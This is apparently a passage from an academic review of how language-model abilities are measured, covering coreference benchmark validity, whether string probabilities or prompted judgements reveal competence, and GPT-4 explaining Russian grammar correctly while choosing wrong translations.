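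Porada finds problems with both convergent and discriminant validity. Systems rank differently on Winograd-style items than on ordinary pronouns, so the two measures do not converge. To check discriminant validity, Porada compares five coreference systems while controlling for the underlying language model. With that control, most of the progress reported over five years disappeared. A five-year-old design came within one F1 point of the newest and did better on unfamiliar genres. The benchmark scores had partly measured the underlying language models, although researchers credited the designs built on them.

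Coreference also has no agreed definition. Seven widely used datasets define and annotate it differently, and these differences often coincided with differences in model performance across datasets. A model that scores low on a new dataset may therefore have learned another definition of coreference rather than failed to generalise. Porada notes that this evidence is correlational and treats validity as a matter of degree.

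Porada's thesis uses "generalise" in two senses. In machine learning, a result generalises if it holds for new items from the same source, while in measurement theory it should also hold beyond the particular experiment. Porada concludes that coreference benchmarks support only limited conclusions beyond the experiment itself, and that language models score well on these benchmarks but generalise poorly when the context changes.

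The claim about models has weaker support than the claim about benchmarks. Its clearest evidence is a test in which models rated the plausibility of simple events, a judgement that resolving a pronoun often requires. Models could rate "a person breathing" as highly plausible and "a dentist breathing" as implausible, although dentists are people. The experiment dates from 2021 and used systems based on RoBERTa, so it can't show that current models are equally inconsistent, but the criticism of the benchmarks doesn't depend on this result.

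### Probabilities, judgements and which of them counts

Hu and Levy suggest that if models have a competence, it is the information in their string probabilities, and that answers to prompts are performance. Song and colleagues found little agreement between answers to prompts and string probabilities, and infer that a model's stated knowledge of grammar is real but separate from the knowledge it uses to assign probabilities.

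Pasternak accepts this separation for the sake of argument and offers two interpretations. The first is that the knowledge behind a prompted judgement is merely factual, like knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening, and only probabilities measure competence. The second is that probabilities correspond to producing language and judgements to understanding it, and neither is the true measure of competence. People also show gaps between understanding and producing language. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 children, who typically understood words and forms before they could produce them.

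Probabilities are not a pure measure of competence either, because they also depend on how often people express a given message, as Hu and colleagues showed with the example of several moons. If a prompted answer were only a report on the probabilities, it would be hard to explain why some large models are more accurate when prompted. A defender of probabilities could reply that they contain the knowledge, but that comparing two raw scores doesn't extract it cleanly.

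The comparison with production and understanding is also difficult because the probability test measures some understanding. A model has to interpret the sentence about the grandmother to give "She still cooks" a high probability after it. Scoring a finished text also differs from writing one, since some translation systems choose the right German pronoun far more often than they write it. A real test of production would have the model write, and *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* points out that researchers rarely compare such tests directly with tests of judgement.

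### A correct explanation beside a wrong choice

Raters accepted GPT-4's explanation in 44 responses where it chose the wrong Russian translation. Some of those explanations may have been too vague to deserve acceptance, but each of these views leads to a different conclusion about the rest.

If only probabilities measure competence, the responses can't show whether the model is competent, because both the choice and the explanation are answers to a prompt. GPT-4 could state a rule of Russian grammar, but it is unknown whether it also used that rule in assigning probabilities. Treating production and understanding as separate abilities doesn't explain why the choice and the explanation conflicted either. The model had to understand the candidates to give both answers, so something else must have made them differ.

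Callegari and Simonsen's position implies that the choice and the explanation are two records of behaviour, each of which predicts how often GPT-4 will do that same task well, and that neither reveals a competence behind both. For Millière and Rathkopf, GPT-4 may have known the rule but failed to apply it because of an obstacle such as a preference for the first option. For Mancoridis and colleagues, a wrong choice after a correct explanation would suggest that explaining a rule is poor evidence of understanding in a model, even though it is good evidence in a person.

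Experiments could help determine whether an obstacle or a misunderstanding caused GPT-4's wrong choices. If GPT-4 chose correctly once the options were swapped, or once it had to explain before choosing, an obstacle would be the more likely cause. A misunderstanding should persist through such changes and produce the same kind of error across items, like the five-eight-five haiku. As a first check, researchers could use the annotations that Wang and colleagues released to sort the wrong choices by the Russian ending or verb that GPT-4 preferred.
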